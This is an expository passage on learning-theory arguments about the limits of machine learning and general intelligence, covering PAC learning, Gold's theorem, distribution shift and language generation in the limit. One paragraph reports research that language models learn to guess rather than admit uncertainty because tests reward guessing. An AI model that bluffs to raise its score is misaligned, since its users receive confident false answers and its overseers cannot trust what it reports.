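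The premise about learning refers to a real theorem about sample compression schemes. *Dual VC Dimension Obstructs Sample Compression by Embeddings* (2024) explains that in such a scheme, a compressor keeps a few of the labelled examples, sometimes with a few extra bits of information. A reconstructor then turns these into a rule that labels the whole sample correctly. For upright rectangles, four examples are enough for a sample of any size, because the compressor can keep the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest positive examples and the reconstructor can draw the smallest rectangle around them.

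Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth showed in 1986 that a class with such a scheme is learnable. A sample of 500 contains about 2.6 billion sets of four examples, so the reconstructor can produce only about that many rules. Each rule is tested on the other 496 examples. A rule with an error above 0.05 passes all 496 tests with probability at most e^(−24.8), and multiplying this by 2.6 billion gives about 0.04. The learner therefore has at least a 95 percent chance of getting a rule with an error of at most 0.05.

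Conversely, Shay Moran and Amir Yehudayoff proved in *Sample compression schemes for VC classes* (2015) that every class of finite VC dimension d has a compression scheme whose size depends only on d. The size of their scheme is exponential in d, and Cai, Gupta and colleagues reduced it to roughly d² log² d in *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (2026). It is still unknown whether a size proportional to d is always enough.

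All of this concerns compressing the training examples and does not limit what the learned rule does with a new case. For example, a program can learn to expand abbreviations, turning "St" into "Street" or "Saint" depending on the words around it. Its training examples compress well because they follow a pattern, yet the rule it learns restores missing text. In Saba's argument, "compression" refers to the sample in one premise and to the sentence in the other, so the contradiction does not follow. Background knowledge that all speakers share may even help a learner, because it is a regularity throughout the sample.

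### The trophy and the suitcase

Saba also uses the example "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too small." Here "it" refers to the suitcase, but if the last word is "big", it refers to the trophy. Saba argues that "small" and "big" occur equally often in the same contexts, so statistics cannot distinguish the two sentences. Saba also argues that a data-driven system has no general category of containers, so it must see examples with bags, suitcases and briefcases separately. Including other changes, such as "although" for "because", Saba estimates that a system would need to see about 40,000,000 variations of the sentence.

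This estimate assumes a learner that memorises cases, like the one that had to taste nearly every kind of mushroom. A neural network instead represents each word as a list of numbers. Words that people use in similar ways get similar lists, so much of what the network learns about suitcases carries over to briefcases. Statistics can also separate the two sentences once a noun replaces "it". "Because the suitcase was too small" is a more likely ending than "because the trophy was too small". In 2018, Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le had language models answer such questions by making this comparison, with modest success.

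Later models did much better, and some had done so before Saba's essay appeared. In 2019 Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues trained the language model RoBERTa on about 40,000 puzzles of this kind, a thousandth of Saba's estimate, and it solved 90 percent of a standard set of 273. GPT-3 solved 88 percent in 2020 with no special training on such puzzles. Both models had already been trained on a lot of ordinary text. GPT-3's text included some of the test sentences, but OpenAI found that leaving those out of the test lowered its score by less than three percentage points.

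Saba also argues that neural networks cannot distinguish two descriptions of the same thing, such as "Aristotle" and "the tutor of Alexander the Great", because they work only with numerical values. But a language model represents phrases by their words and the contexts they occur in, not by the person they refer to, so it gives the two phrases different lists of numbers.

### The meaning of "every"

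Asher, Bhar and colleagues make a more technical argument for exactness in *Limits for learning with Language Models* (2023). They argue that approximate success is not enough for a robot told to tighten every screw on a door, and they claim to prove that language models cannot learn what "every" means.

In their set-up, a model reads a list such as "object 1 is blue, object 2 is blue, object 3 is red" and has to judge whether everything on it is blue. It trains on lists up to some length and must then judge longer ones, including infinite ones. The proof needs either of two assumptions about the model:

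- Before training, it gives equal weight to every possible way of classifying the lists.
- The probability it gives to a list falls towards zero as the list gets longer.

The first assumption, which underlies Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem, removes any inductive bias. A learner without such bias has no basis for treating a list of eleven objects like a list of ten. A learner restricted to two-state finite automata does much better. There are seven possible lists of up to two objects, each blue or red, counting the empty list. Only one two-state automaton classifies all seven correctly. It starts in an accepting state, moves to a rejecting state at the first red object, and stays there. It also classifies every longer list correctly, so seven examples are enough to learn the rule exactly for lists of any finite length.

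The second assumption is true of ordinary language models, but it matters only because Asher and colleagues' definition of learning requires the probability of every correct list to stay above some fixed level. Any particular long text is improbable, just as any particular series of 100 coin tosses is. But a reader can still tell whether the series contains a tail, and a model's confidence in the answer "yes" or "no" need not fall as the list grows.

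Asher and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether their results hold under other assumptions about learning. They also tested several language models. BERT, an early one, answered yes on all ten of its two-object tests, although the right answer to five was no. RoBERTa recognised only 4 of 53 lists that contained an exception, and none of those with five or more objects. ChatGPT did better, but its answers were inconsistent from day to day. The theorem does not explain these failures well, because it predicts failure only beyond some unspecified length and BERT failed on the shortest lists it was given.

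### Errors that a language model cannot avoid

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a learning-theoretic argument about errors that does not depend on a special definition of learning. They consider a base model, which has completed only the first stage of training, where it learns to match the distribution of a large body of text. Even if that text contains no errors, the model will usually produce some. The proof compares producing true statements with recognising them. Let V be the set of true statements and E the set of plausible false ones.

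1. Make a test in which half of the statements are true ones, drawn as in the training text, and half are drawn evenly from E. Use the model as a judge that accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|.
2. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts a tenth of the false statements. Since each has a probability above 1/|E|, the model produces one of them at least a tenth of the time.
3. Suppose the judge also wrongly rejects true statements that make up a tenth of the training text. Together, the model gives these a probability of at most |V|/|E|, which is small if there are many more ways to be wrong than right. If the model gives all rejected statements together about the right total probability, nearly a tenth of its output must consist of rejected false statements.
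4. The judge is wrong on a tenth of the test, and the model produces errors nearly two tenths of the time.

In general, the model's error rate is at least twice the judge's, minus both |V|/|E| and any mismatch in the total probability in step 3. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is only about 1/364. Birthdays also follow no pattern, so a learner cannot judge a claim about a birthday it has never seen. The analysis reproduces an earlier result from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

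A finished system can still avoid these errors. A model that answers "I don't know" whenever it is unsure makes no false statements, although it no longer matches the distribution of its training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that later training often fails to produce such a model because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing raises the expected score. People cannot work out a stranger's birthday either, and they also sometimes bluff in exams when they don't know the answer.

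### Whether human behaviour has a distribution to sample

PAC learning assumes that the training examples and the new cases come from the same source. Landgrebe and Smith (2021), in *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence*, deny that living things provide such a source. They contrast complex systems, including people, animals and the weather, with systems such as steam engines, which stay within a fixed range of possible states and visit those states with stable frequencies over time. Physicists call the second property ergodicity. Complex systems acquire new kinds of behaviour and change with their surroundings, so Landgrebe and Smith argue that our sample is never representative, however long we observe them.

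They conclude that machines cannot learn to hold real conversations, because recorded conversations never represent future ones. They also give the example of a self-driving car in San Francisco that meets a low-flying flock of birds just as a child runs into the road after a ball. Nobody can sample such combinations adequately in advance.

Their book develops this into a general proof. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue as follows.

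1. AGI requires technology at least as intelligent as people.
2. The only way to build it is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. An emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system, and the human nervous system is one.
5. Therefore AGI is impossible.

They mean "impossible" in the sense that it is impossible to write a program that decides, for any given program, whether it will ever stop. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that they give no proof of that kind. Their evidence is that existing mathematics cannot model complex systems perfectly, which doesn't rule out new mathematics. More importantly, Rapaport doubts that perfect models are necessary, since people also act on incomplete models, and they drive, converse and handle emergencies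 imperfectly. Rapaport agrees that statistical learning alone may not be enough for AGI, and suggests combining it with other methods.

Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, makes a related point about the word "emulate". Predicting where a particular hurricane will come ashore requires an accurate model of that hurricane, but simulating realistic hurricanes in general does not. Simon argues that building an AGI is more like simulating realistic hurricanes, since an AGI doesn't have to reproduce any particular person's thoughts. Simon also questions whether people cope with complex systems such as hurricanes and stock markets. To the extent that they do, they rely on flawed approximations, and computer models of hurricanes are among the best of these.

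Landgrebe and Smith are partly mistaken about what learning requires of its samples. They write that samples must come from certain standard families of distributions or from a distribution that can be reliably estimated. PAC learning requires neither, because its guarantee covers every distribution. But it does require the distribution to stay the same, and people's behaviour changes.

Some of their examples are also out of date. Waymo's cars have carried paying passengers through San Francisco without a driver since 2023. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people chatted for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5, instructed to play a human character, and picked the model as the human 73 percent of the time. These systems show that a sample can be useful without representing everything that might happen.

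### How much a change of source can cost

Between a source that never changes and one that changes without limit, there are many intermediate cases. Shai Ben-David, John Blitzer and colleagues published a bound for these in 2010. It covers a learner that trains on one source, the old one, and faces its test on another, the new one. Leaving out the terms for sampling error, every rule h in the hypothesis class satisfies

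error of h on the new source ≤ error of h on the old source + Δ + λ.

Δ measures how much the two sources differ for this hypothesis class. Any two rules in the class disagree at some rate on the old source and at some rate on the new one, and Δ is the largest difference between these two rates over all pairs of rules. A change in the cases does not affect Δ if every pair of rules still disagrees as often as before.

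λ measures whether one rule could suit both sources. It is the smallest total that any rule in the class achieves when we add its errors on the two sources. If a mushroom is edible in one country and an identical-looking one is poisonous in another, no rule based on appearance will do well in both, and λ is large.

Suppose a rule errs on 2 percent of the old cases. Some pair of rules disagrees on 5 percent of the old cases and 15 percent of the new ones, and no pair shows a larger difference, so Δ is 10 percentage points. If λ is 3 points, the rule errs on at most 2 + 10 + 3 = 15 percent of the new cases.

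The proof compares h with the rule h* that achieves λ. On the new source, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most Δ higher on the new source than on the old one. On the old source, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong. Combining these facts gives the bound.

A learner can estimate Δ without labels from the new source, because Δ depends only on where rules disagree. It cannot estimate λ without those labels, because the new cases may look exactly like the old ones but have different labels. The bound therefore supports part of what Landgrebe and Smith say, since past data guarantee nothing without some assumption about how the new source relates to the old one. But their conclusion also requires the relevant changes to be so large that no useful rule survives them. Whether they are that large has to be measured, because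 the theory does not settle it.

Shifts can sharply reduce accuracy. In 2021 Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues published results for a network that detects tumours in tissue images. It correctly classified 93 percent of new images from the hospitals that had supplied its training data, but only 70 percent of those from another hospital. Differences in staining and equipment can cause a network to make errors even when a pathologist would ignore them.

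Broader training data can reduce the harm. Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a network called CLIP on 400 million captioned images from the internet. In 2021 they compared it with an older network trained only on ImageNet. Both classified 76 percent of ImageNet's own test photographs correctly. On photographs of household objects in unusual positions, CLIP scored 72 percent and the older network 33 percent. On sketches, CLIP scored 60 percent and the older network 25 percent. Alex Fang and colleagues found in 2022 that the variety of the training images was the main reason for CLIP's advantage. Training images that already include sketches and odd angles differ less from the images a network is later given. But CLIP still scored lower on sketches than on ImageNet's photographs, so variety reduced the problem without removing it. No collection can include kinds of events that nobody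 has recorded.

### Learners that have to act

In the basic PAC model, the learner's answers have no effect on what it sees next, whereas an agent's actions affect which data it collects. Suppose a lock opens for one six-digit code and gives no hint when a code is wrong. If all codes are equally likely, an agent needs about 500,000 attempts on average, and each further digit multiplies this number by ten. Extra computing power does not help, because a failed attempt rules out only one code.

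The same lock is easy as a PAC problem, where the learner only has to label codes as "opens" or "does not open". If its sample contains the working code, the learner can remember it. Otherwise it can answer "does not open" every time, which is wrong for only one code in a million if the codes are equally likely. The learner then meets almost any standard of accuracy but cannot open the lock. An agent may need the rare case that a PAC learner is allowed to ignore, so this version of the argument from misfit identifies a gap in the basic model.

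Theorists have extended PAC learning to cover agents whose actions affect what happens next. In the usual setting, called a Markov decision process, the agent is always in one of a finite number of states. Each action brings a reward and leads to a next state with fixed probabilities the agent doesn't know at the start. In 1994 Claude-Nicolas Fiechter gave an algorithm with a PAC guarantee for agents that can return to a starting state whenever they choose. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh removed the need for such resets in 1998, and Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published a simpler algorithm, R-max, in 2002.

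R-max plans as if any action it has not yet tried often enough in a given state will bring the highest possible reward. Either the plan works well, or it leads the agent to try something unfamiliar and learn from the result. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent falls more than ε short of the best possible performance on only a limited number of steps. This number grows polynomially with the numbers of states and actions, with 1/ε, and with how far ahead the agent has to plan.

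Systematic exploration matters even when a task reveals partial progress. If the lock clicks after each correct digit and resets after a wrong one, an agent that tracks the clicks opens it within 55 attempts, while an agent that enters digits at random still has a one-in-a-million chance on each attempt.

These guarantees become weak when there are very many states. An agent that observes 300 yes/no features could face 2^300 states. Nan Jiang and colleagues proved in 2017 that the number of attempts need not depend on the number of states if the problem has a kind of structure they call low Bellman rank. But structure that is enough for prediction is not always enough for action. Simon Du and colleagues showed in 2020 that an agent may need exponentially many attempts even when a simple linear formula closely approximates the value of every action.

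Imitating someone else avoids much of the searching. One demonstration is enough to open the silent lock. But small errors can add up, because a mistake can take the learner into situations the demonstrator never faced. Suppose a learner imitates a driver and has a 1 percent chance of going wrong at each of 100 steps. If it always recovers at once, it makes one mistake on average. If it never recovers after leaving the road, it spends an average of about 37 steps off the road. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that the total error can grow with the square of the number of steps. In 2011, they and Geoffrey Gordon proposed a remedy in which the learner drives, the expert says what to do in the situations the learner gets into, and the learner trains on those answers too. Under suitable conditions, the total error then grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

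Some mistakes allow no recovery. If an agent must choose between two unmarked doors, one of which destroys it, no method of learning by trial can make the first choice safe. The guarantee for R-max does not exclude this outcome, because it is relative to the best performance possible from the agent's current state, and a destroyed agent has no way to improve. An agent can avoid such traps only with information from another source, such as a warning, a simulation or a record of what happened to others. People depend on the same sources, and usually learn which mushrooms are deadly without eating them. A passive learner has an advantage here, since somebody else has already taken the risk of finding out the labels.

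### A learning problem that mathematics cannot settle

Saba cites *Learnability can be undecidable*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019. Its title suggests a stronger limit than anything above. An earlier version, *A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms* (Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues, 2017), describes a learning problem that ZFC, the standard set of axioms for mathematics, can prove neither learnable nor unlearnable.

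The problem resembles choosing an audience for an advertisement. The learner sees a sample of a website's visitors and has to pick a permitted group that will include nearly as many future visitors as possible. In the undecidable version, each visitor is a real number between 0 and 1, and the permitted groups are all the finite sets of such numbers.

Ben-David and colleagues show that this is equivalent to a game about compression. Alice has a finite set of numbers and sends Bob a few of them. Bob must name a finite set that contains all of Alice's numbers. If they use only whole numbers from zero upwards, Alice can send the largest, and Bob names every whole number up to it. This strategy fails for real numbers, because infinitely many of them lie below any one. For real numbers, a strategy in which Alice never sends more than k numbers, for some fixed k, exists if and only if there are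 only finitely many sizes of infinity between the whole numbers and the real numbers. ZFC does not determine whether this is the case.

The result depends on counting any mathematical function from samples to answers as a learner, even one that no computer could compute. Hart (2019), in *Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis*, argues that the problem is not really undecidable, because no algorithm solves it. Taylor (2019), in *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms*, points out that the difficulty also disappears if we allow only numbers that a computer could in principle calculate. These numbers can be listed, so Alice can send whichever of hers comes last on the list. Computing that list may be impossible, but a learning function exists, so the question no longer depends on the axioms.

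Ordinary PAC learning does not have this problem, because a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Reyzin, in *Unprovability comes to machine learning*, explains that this kind of measure is too simple for unprovability to arise. Variants of the model can still have the problem. Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026), in *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*, found a class of VC dimension two whose learnability is undecidable when the learner sees only positive examples, must answer with a rule from the class, and may not use random numbers. A learner that may use random numbers provably succeeds on the same class. The undecidability also requires an enormous infinite set of possible cases, and it cannot arise when the cases can be listed one after another, as all texts, images and other digital files can.

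## The reply that human learners obey the same theorems

The proofs in PAC learning theory do not depend on what a learner is made of. Anything that receives examples and ends up with a rule counts as a learner, and people appear to qualify. This gives a short reply to the claim that the theorems rule out general intelligence:

1. The theorems limit every learner that works from examples, whether it is a machine or an organism.
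2. People are learners of this kind.
3. People have general intelligence.
4. So a learner can be subject to the theorems and still have general intelligence.
5. Therefore the theorems alone do not show that machine learning cannot produce general intelligence.

The reply uses human learners as a counterexample. If it is sound, nobody can infer from the theorems alone that machine learning cannot reach general intelligence, but it gives no reason to expect any particular method to succeed. Premise 3 is true by definition, since human ability is the standard for general intelligence. Premises 1 and 2 need more support.

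### Whether the theorems apply to brains

Premise 1 holds for the theorems about sample size. The no-free-lunch proof relies on coin tosses, which no learner can predict, even one that can do something no computer can.

The theorems about computing time concern efficient algorithms, so they apply to people only if an ordinary computer could simulate a learning brain without taking exponentially longer. Some writers deny that it could. Guerzhoy mentions the physicist Roger Penrose's proposal that human thought may be computation in some sense, but of a kind that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, cannot carry out. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, criticise a reply to their own impossibility argument. The reply rests on the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which holds that a universal computer can simulate any finite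 physical process. If brains can do things that computers cannot, people are no counterexample to the argument from too much computation. But the case against machines would then depend on a claim about brains rather than on learning theory.

Everyday experience suggests that the limits on computing time also apply to people. For example, nobody learns to read well-encrypted messages by studying many of them next to their originals.

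### The problem of induction

People learn from examples, although a much older argument seems to show that they can't. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that past cases do not logically guarantee anything about future ones. After 500 black ravens, the next could still be white. *PHYS771 Lecture 15* takes this puzzle as the starting point of computational learning theory, which aims to explain how people learn anyway.

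Scott Aaronson argued in 2011 that PAC theory goes a good way towards an explanation. If more than 1 percent of ravens were not black, the chance that 500 randomly chosen ravens would all be black would be below 0.7 percent. A sample of 500 black ravens is therefore strong evidence that at least 99 percent of ravens are black, provided that later ravens come from the same source as the sample, but it does not establish that all of them are.

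In an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Valiant said that computer science has solved the problem of induction, in the sense that it has given the problem one precise meaning and answered that version. The answer still depends on what nature is like. The philosopher Michael Strevens, discussing statistical learning theory, notes that assuming the required kind of regularity means assuming a certain uniformity in nature. Guerzhoy calls the success of induction a contingent fact about the universe, and concludes that anyone who thinks induction is impossible in our universe has to give evidence about it. Machines and people both need the regularity, and neither can prove in advance that it will continue.

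Aaronson's most serious reservation about the PAC model was that it leaves out distribution shift. The model fits a student who prepares for an exam by solving last year's problems, but not Einstein, who predicted phenomena unlike anything anyone had observed. Aaronson said that finding a mathematical model of this explanatory kind of learning was an open problem. Premise 2 is therefore true of only part of human learning.

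### Valiant on how people learn concepts

That part may still be large. Valiant designed the 1984 model with people in mind. The paper sets aside skills that seem to be genetically programmed and those that consist of following memorised instructions. The remaining skills include recognising a table, which people learn to do without being able to state the procedure they use.

Valiant imagines a world of robots and elephants to illustrate how such a skill can spread. One robot has worked out a rule for recognising elephants. If the rule has a suitable logical form, the robot can teach the others by calling out "elephant" each time one turns up. The robots will then agree about nearly all the animals they normally meet, but may disagree about strange cases that never come up. Valiant suggests that human concepts are similar, and that philosophical thought experiments about bizarre situations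 may therefore be meaningless. On this view, human understanding of ordinary words is only probably approximately correct.

The same paper concludes that if only fairly simple concepts are learnable from examples, a teacher can convey complicated ones only by building them up from simple ones, and has to choose, name and order the intermediate concepts much as a programmer would. The elimination algorithm shows why this helps. Given 100 yes/no features, it starts with about 20,000 possible conditions if each condition joins two features with "or", but about 18 quadrillion if each joins ten. Once a learner has a name for a useful combination of features, the learner can treat it as a single feature in the next lesson. Valiant hoped the theory would show how large a step a learner can take without such help.

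Valiant (2013), in *Probably Approximately Correct*, adds evidence from everyday life. Young children can sort apples from balls even when both are red and round. Different children have seen different apples, yet they largely agree about new ones. PAC theory would predict this if the children drew their examples from similar sources and shared a suitable inductive bias. Valiant calls such skills "theoryless" because people do these tasks well without a scientific theory, as a bird copes with gravity without knowing physics. Psychologists have also found in laboratory experiments that people have much more difficulty learning some kinds of rule than others.

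### Evolution as a learner

People do not start from nothing, though. A critic can say that they learn from so few examples because they are born knowing a great deal, so they are not the kind of learner the theorems describe.

Valiant answers that this knowledge also came from learning. In Quanta Magazine's *Searching for the Algorithms Underlying Life*, he argues that everything an individual knows must have come from either their own learning or evolution, so one theory should cover both. His 2013 book uses the word "ecorithm" for any algorithm that becomes effective in an unfamiliar environment by interacting with it, whether it runs in a computer, a brain or a species. When a species learns, survival takes the place of a teacher's labels.

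The book derives this view from the assumption that life has a mechanistic explanation. Any mechanical process is a computation, and Valiant defines ecorithms to include every computation that interacts with an environment. But because this definition covers every possible mechanism, it can't be used to identify the one at work, and Valiant advises caution about the argument.

In Valiant's formal model of evolution, published in 2009, an organism's genes determine its response to each set of conditions, such as which proteins to make, and an ideal rule gives the most beneficial response. The organism's performance is its average agreement with this rule. Each generation produces a limited number of variants, and selection favours those that perform measurably better. A class of ideal rules is evolvable if this process comes close to any rule in the class within a polynomial number of generations.

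Selection in this model responds only to averages over many events, which makes evolution a kind of statistical query learner. Such learners provably cannot learn parity efficiently, so in the model no species could efficiently evolve a response that depends on whether an odd number of some large set of conditions holds. Evolution is therefore a weaker learner than PAC theory allows in general, and premise 1 applies to it even more strongly.

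It is less clear that the model fits real evolution. Valiant accepts that species evolved by variation and selection, but says nobody has shown that any specific version of this process could produce existing life in the time available. For all anyone has shown, the versions we can describe might have needed a million times as long. In *Review of Probably Approximate Correct*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis asks how one could list the problems that the environment might have posed, and why a species should need to be able to solve them all. Small changes in how one states a learning problem can also greatly affect whether it is learnable, so a rough model may mislead. Davis adds that such an analysis could hardly distinguish a theory of evolution that needs 40 million years from one that needs 4 billion, though it might distinguish both from one that needs 10^20,000 years.

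The reply requires only that people's inborn knowledge came from a natural process that took a finite time, so it can hold even if Valiant's model is wrong in its details.

### Guerzhoy's argument from the origin of language

Guerzhoy builds an argument on this weaker claim. A physical process on Earth produced organisms with human-level language. Suppose that producing such organisms is computationally intractable if P and NP differ. Then either P equals NP, or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. We might fail to notice how unlikely the event was, because only a planet where it happened has anyone to discuss it. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt that P and NP differ than to believe in such an event. A sceptic who assumes they differ may therefore be begging the question.

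A simpler response is to deny that producing such organisms is intractable. Someone who believes that P ≠ NP can consistently do so. The argument is most useful as a case for this denial, because anyone who says that no feasible process can produce human-level language has to explain how humans came to have it.

The conclusion is harder to apply to machine learning. The engineer in the 2024 paper has to reproduce behaviour that already exists, whereas evolution had no target fixed in advance, and human language is whatever its speakers ended up with. Evolution also ran on an entire planet for billions of years, so a process can be feasible for nature and still be far beyond any company's budget. Finally, one success at one problem size does not refute a claim of intractability, so evolution's success would be only weak evidence that P equals NP.

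### Gold's theorem and innate grammar

Linguists and psychologists have had a similar dispute, which began with a learning model that E. Mark Gold introduced in the 1960s. In this model, a learner hears an endless series of sentences from an unknown language, in any order, with every sentence of the language appearing at least once. Nobody tells the learner which strings of words are not sentences. After each sentence, the learner guesses which language it is hearing. It identifies the language "in the limit" if, from some point on, it always gives the same correct answer.

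Gold proved in 1967 that no learner can do this for every language in certain simple classes. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) explains the logic, and a toy example illustrates it. Let L₁ contain "It is good" and "It is very good". L₂ also allows two "very"s, L₃ allows three, and so on, while L∞ allows any number. An adversary can defeat any learner as follows.

1. Repeat the sentences of L₁ until the learner guesses L₁.
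2. Add the sentence with two "very"s, and repeat the sentences of L₂ until the learner guesses L₂. Continue in the same way with L₃, L₄ and the rest.
3. If the learner at some stage never makes the expected guess, keep repeating the sentences of that stage. The learner then fails to identify that language.
4. If the learner always makes the expected guess, the series eventually includes every sentence of L∞. The learner has changed its mind infinitely often, so it fails to identify L∞.

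All these languages are regular, meaning that finite automata can recognise them, so the class of regular languages cannot be identified from sentences alone. According to Gold's abstract in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, a learner who hears both sentences and non-sentences, correctly labelled, can identify even the much richer class of context-sensitive languages.

Johnson corrects several common misreadings of the theorem. A class that contains a single language is trivially learnable, however complicated the language, because a learner that always guesses that language succeeds. The theorem therefore does not show that some languages are too complicated to learn. It also covers every function from series of sentences to guesses, so it is not limited to learners that are unbiased or have unlimited memory.

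Many researchers used the theorem to argue that children are born with knowledge of grammar. They reasoned that children rarely find out which strings are ungrammatical, yet learn their languages, so something must restrict the languages they consider. Since this restriction must act very early and seemed too complicated to be learned, they concluded that it was innate. Gold had mentioned this possibility and two others: that children receive corrections in some unnoticed form, and that the order in which they hear sentences is restricted.

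The argument for innate grammar and the argument against machine learning both begin with an impossibility theorem. Linguists knew that children learn language, so they looked for an assumption of their theorem that children do not satisfy. Critics of machine learning, by contrast, often treat their theorem as a prediction that machines will fail.

Johnson argues that even the linguists' conclusion does not follow, because it uses "learnable" in two senses. A class of languages is identifiable in Gold's sense if some learner succeeds in every possible environment after some finite time, however long. A class is acquirable if nearly every normal child, in nearly every normal environment, learns the language or something close enough to it within a few years. By one estimate, children do this after about 4.3 million sentences. Neither property implies the other. Gold's proof uses environments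 that no child grows up in, so a learner could fail in those and still succeed in all others. Johnson compares this to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that no calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic but is not a problem for actual calculators.

### Answers that changed the environment

James Horning showed in 1969 that, for a broad class of grammars, a learner can find a correct grammar without any corrections if an adversary doesn't choose the sentences. He assumed that sentences come at random from a grammar that gives each of them a probability. A learner that prefers simpler grammars then settles on a correct one with probability 1.

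The main reason is that a phrase's absence becomes evidence that the language doesn't allow it. Suppose a learner wonders whether its language allows three "very"s in a row. If the more permissive language would produce such a phrase once in 1,000 sentences, the chance of hearing none in 10,000 sentences is about 1 in 22,000. This inference fails against Gold's adversary, which can withhold the phrase for any number of sentences. Dana Angluin showed in 1988 that random sentences do not help if their probabilities can be arbitrary, so the learner needs some assumption about the probabilities. Horning's method is far too slow to use in practice because it works through possible grammars one by one.

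In 2007 Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi applied Solomonoff's universal prediction to language. They assumed only that a computable process, whose shortest description is K bits long, generates what the learner hears. At each word, the learner gives some total probability to ungrammatical continuations. The expected sum of these probabilities over an endless stream of speech is at most K · ln 2. If K were a million, this limit would be about 693,000, or less than one error per 140 words over the first 100 million words, and the errors would eventually stop. But K has to cover everything that affects what people say, not just their grammar, and the method is uncomputable.

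Alexander Clark and Shalom Lappin argued in a 2011 book that the main obstacle to learning a language is computation, not a lack of corrections. They also pointed out that a limit on what a learner can learn can come from a general method that works on only some languages, rather than from a built-in list of permitted grammars. For example, an efficient algorithm that Clark and Rémi Eyraud published in 2007 treats two phrases as interchangeable once it has seen both in the same context. From "the cat slept", "the dog slept" and "the cat purred", it infers "the dog purred". This works for languages in which phrases that share one context share all their contexts, a condition that later algorithms relax. English doesn't meet this condition, because "happy" and "a doctor" can both follow "she is", but only "a doctor" can come before "arrived".

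These answers show that Gold's theorem does not imply that children have innate grammar, though they may still have it. Language models have since learned to write grammatical English from ordinary text, but from far more words than any child hears.

### Answers that changed the goal

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, keep Gold's adversary but give the learner an easier task. From some point on, the learner must produce only new sentences that belong to the language, but it never has to identify the language. They prove that a single algorithm can do this for any list of infinite languages, even an infinite list, without assuming anything about probabilities.

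One of their examples uses sets of whole numbers in place of languages. Each set goes up in equal steps forever from some starting number, or continues in both directions. No learner can identify every such set in the limit. But a learner that has seen two different numbers can always produce a third. It takes the difference between the largest and smallest numbers so far and adds it to the largest. After 5 and 11, it produces 17. The difference must be a whole number of steps, so the answer is always in the set, even though the learner may never learn the step or where the set begins.

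For lists in general, the algorithm discards every candidate language that does not contain all the sentences seen so far. It then looks for a "critical" candidate, which lies entirely inside every earlier candidate still on the list. The true language eventually becomes critical, because the sentences rule out each earlier candidate that does not contain it. From then on, every later critical candidate lies inside the true language, so the algorithm can safely take its sentences from the latest one it has found, without ever identifying the true language.

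But these candidates may keep shrinking, so the algorithm may end up producing only a narrow part of the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces little variety, and compare the algorithm's early mistakes to hallucination. They left open whether this trade-off is unavoidable, as *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) describes. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) found that a large family of language models mostly cannot achieve full breadth without errors when identification is impossible, which settled the question for that family, according to *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024). Research has since turned to learners with limited memory, as in *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026).

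These results show that an impossibility theorem about learning a language can be correct and still leave open whether a learner can speak it. They do not explain how language models work, since for infinite lists they put no limit on the number of examples or the computing time. A similar objection applies to the argument that learning would take too much computation, because a machine could be as capable as a person without reproducing the function behind any person's behaviour. *Language Identification in the Limit* (Shafer, 2021) presents the limitations of Gold's definition as part of the motivation for the PAC model, which replaced the adversary's series with random examples and allowed a small error instead of requiring perfect identification.

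### Finite automata and the other ways people learn

Finite automata also provide an objection to premise 1. Kearns and Valiant proved that finite automata as a class are hard to learn from random examples, but people seem to learn simple ones easily, for instance when they work out how a ticket machine responds to its buttons.

The automata that people learn this way are small. With two input symbols and four states, there are only about a million automata. By the finite-class formula, about 340 examples are enough for ε = δ = 0.05, and a computer can check every automaton almost instantly. With 50 states, about 8,600 examples are enough, but there are roughly 10^185 automata to search. People's success with small automata does not show that they could learn the large ones in Kearns and Valiant's proof, which decrypt messages. People also press buttons to see what happens, which is a way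 of asking questions, and learners that can ask questions have an efficient method for learning automata.

So the objection counts against premise 2 but not premise 1. People learn by asking questions, following instructions and reasoning, as well as from labelled examples. Davis criticises Valiant's book on similar grounds, because PAC learning naturally covers only learning categories from labelled cases. Davis's example is the knowledge that each animal belongs to one species. People presumably learned this, but nobody showed them labelled species. They first had to discover that animals fall into groups whose members resemble and breed with one another.

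Valiant now agrees that people do more than learn from examples. Valiant's 2024 book *The Importance of Being Educable* proposes that a combination of three abilities distinguishes people, which Valiant described to Carroll. People can learn from experience in the PAC sense, chain together things they learned separately, and apply a theory as soon as somebody explains it to them.

PAC theory can partly answer how reliable a chain of rules is. Suppose that one rule infers B from A, another infers C from B, and each fails in at most 1 percent of all cases. Going from A to C then fails in at most 2 percent of cases, and a chain of ten such rules fails in at most 10 percent. These limits hold only if all the rules were reliable on cases from the same source. Valiant is concerned that people learn their rules in different contexts, where no such guarantee applies.

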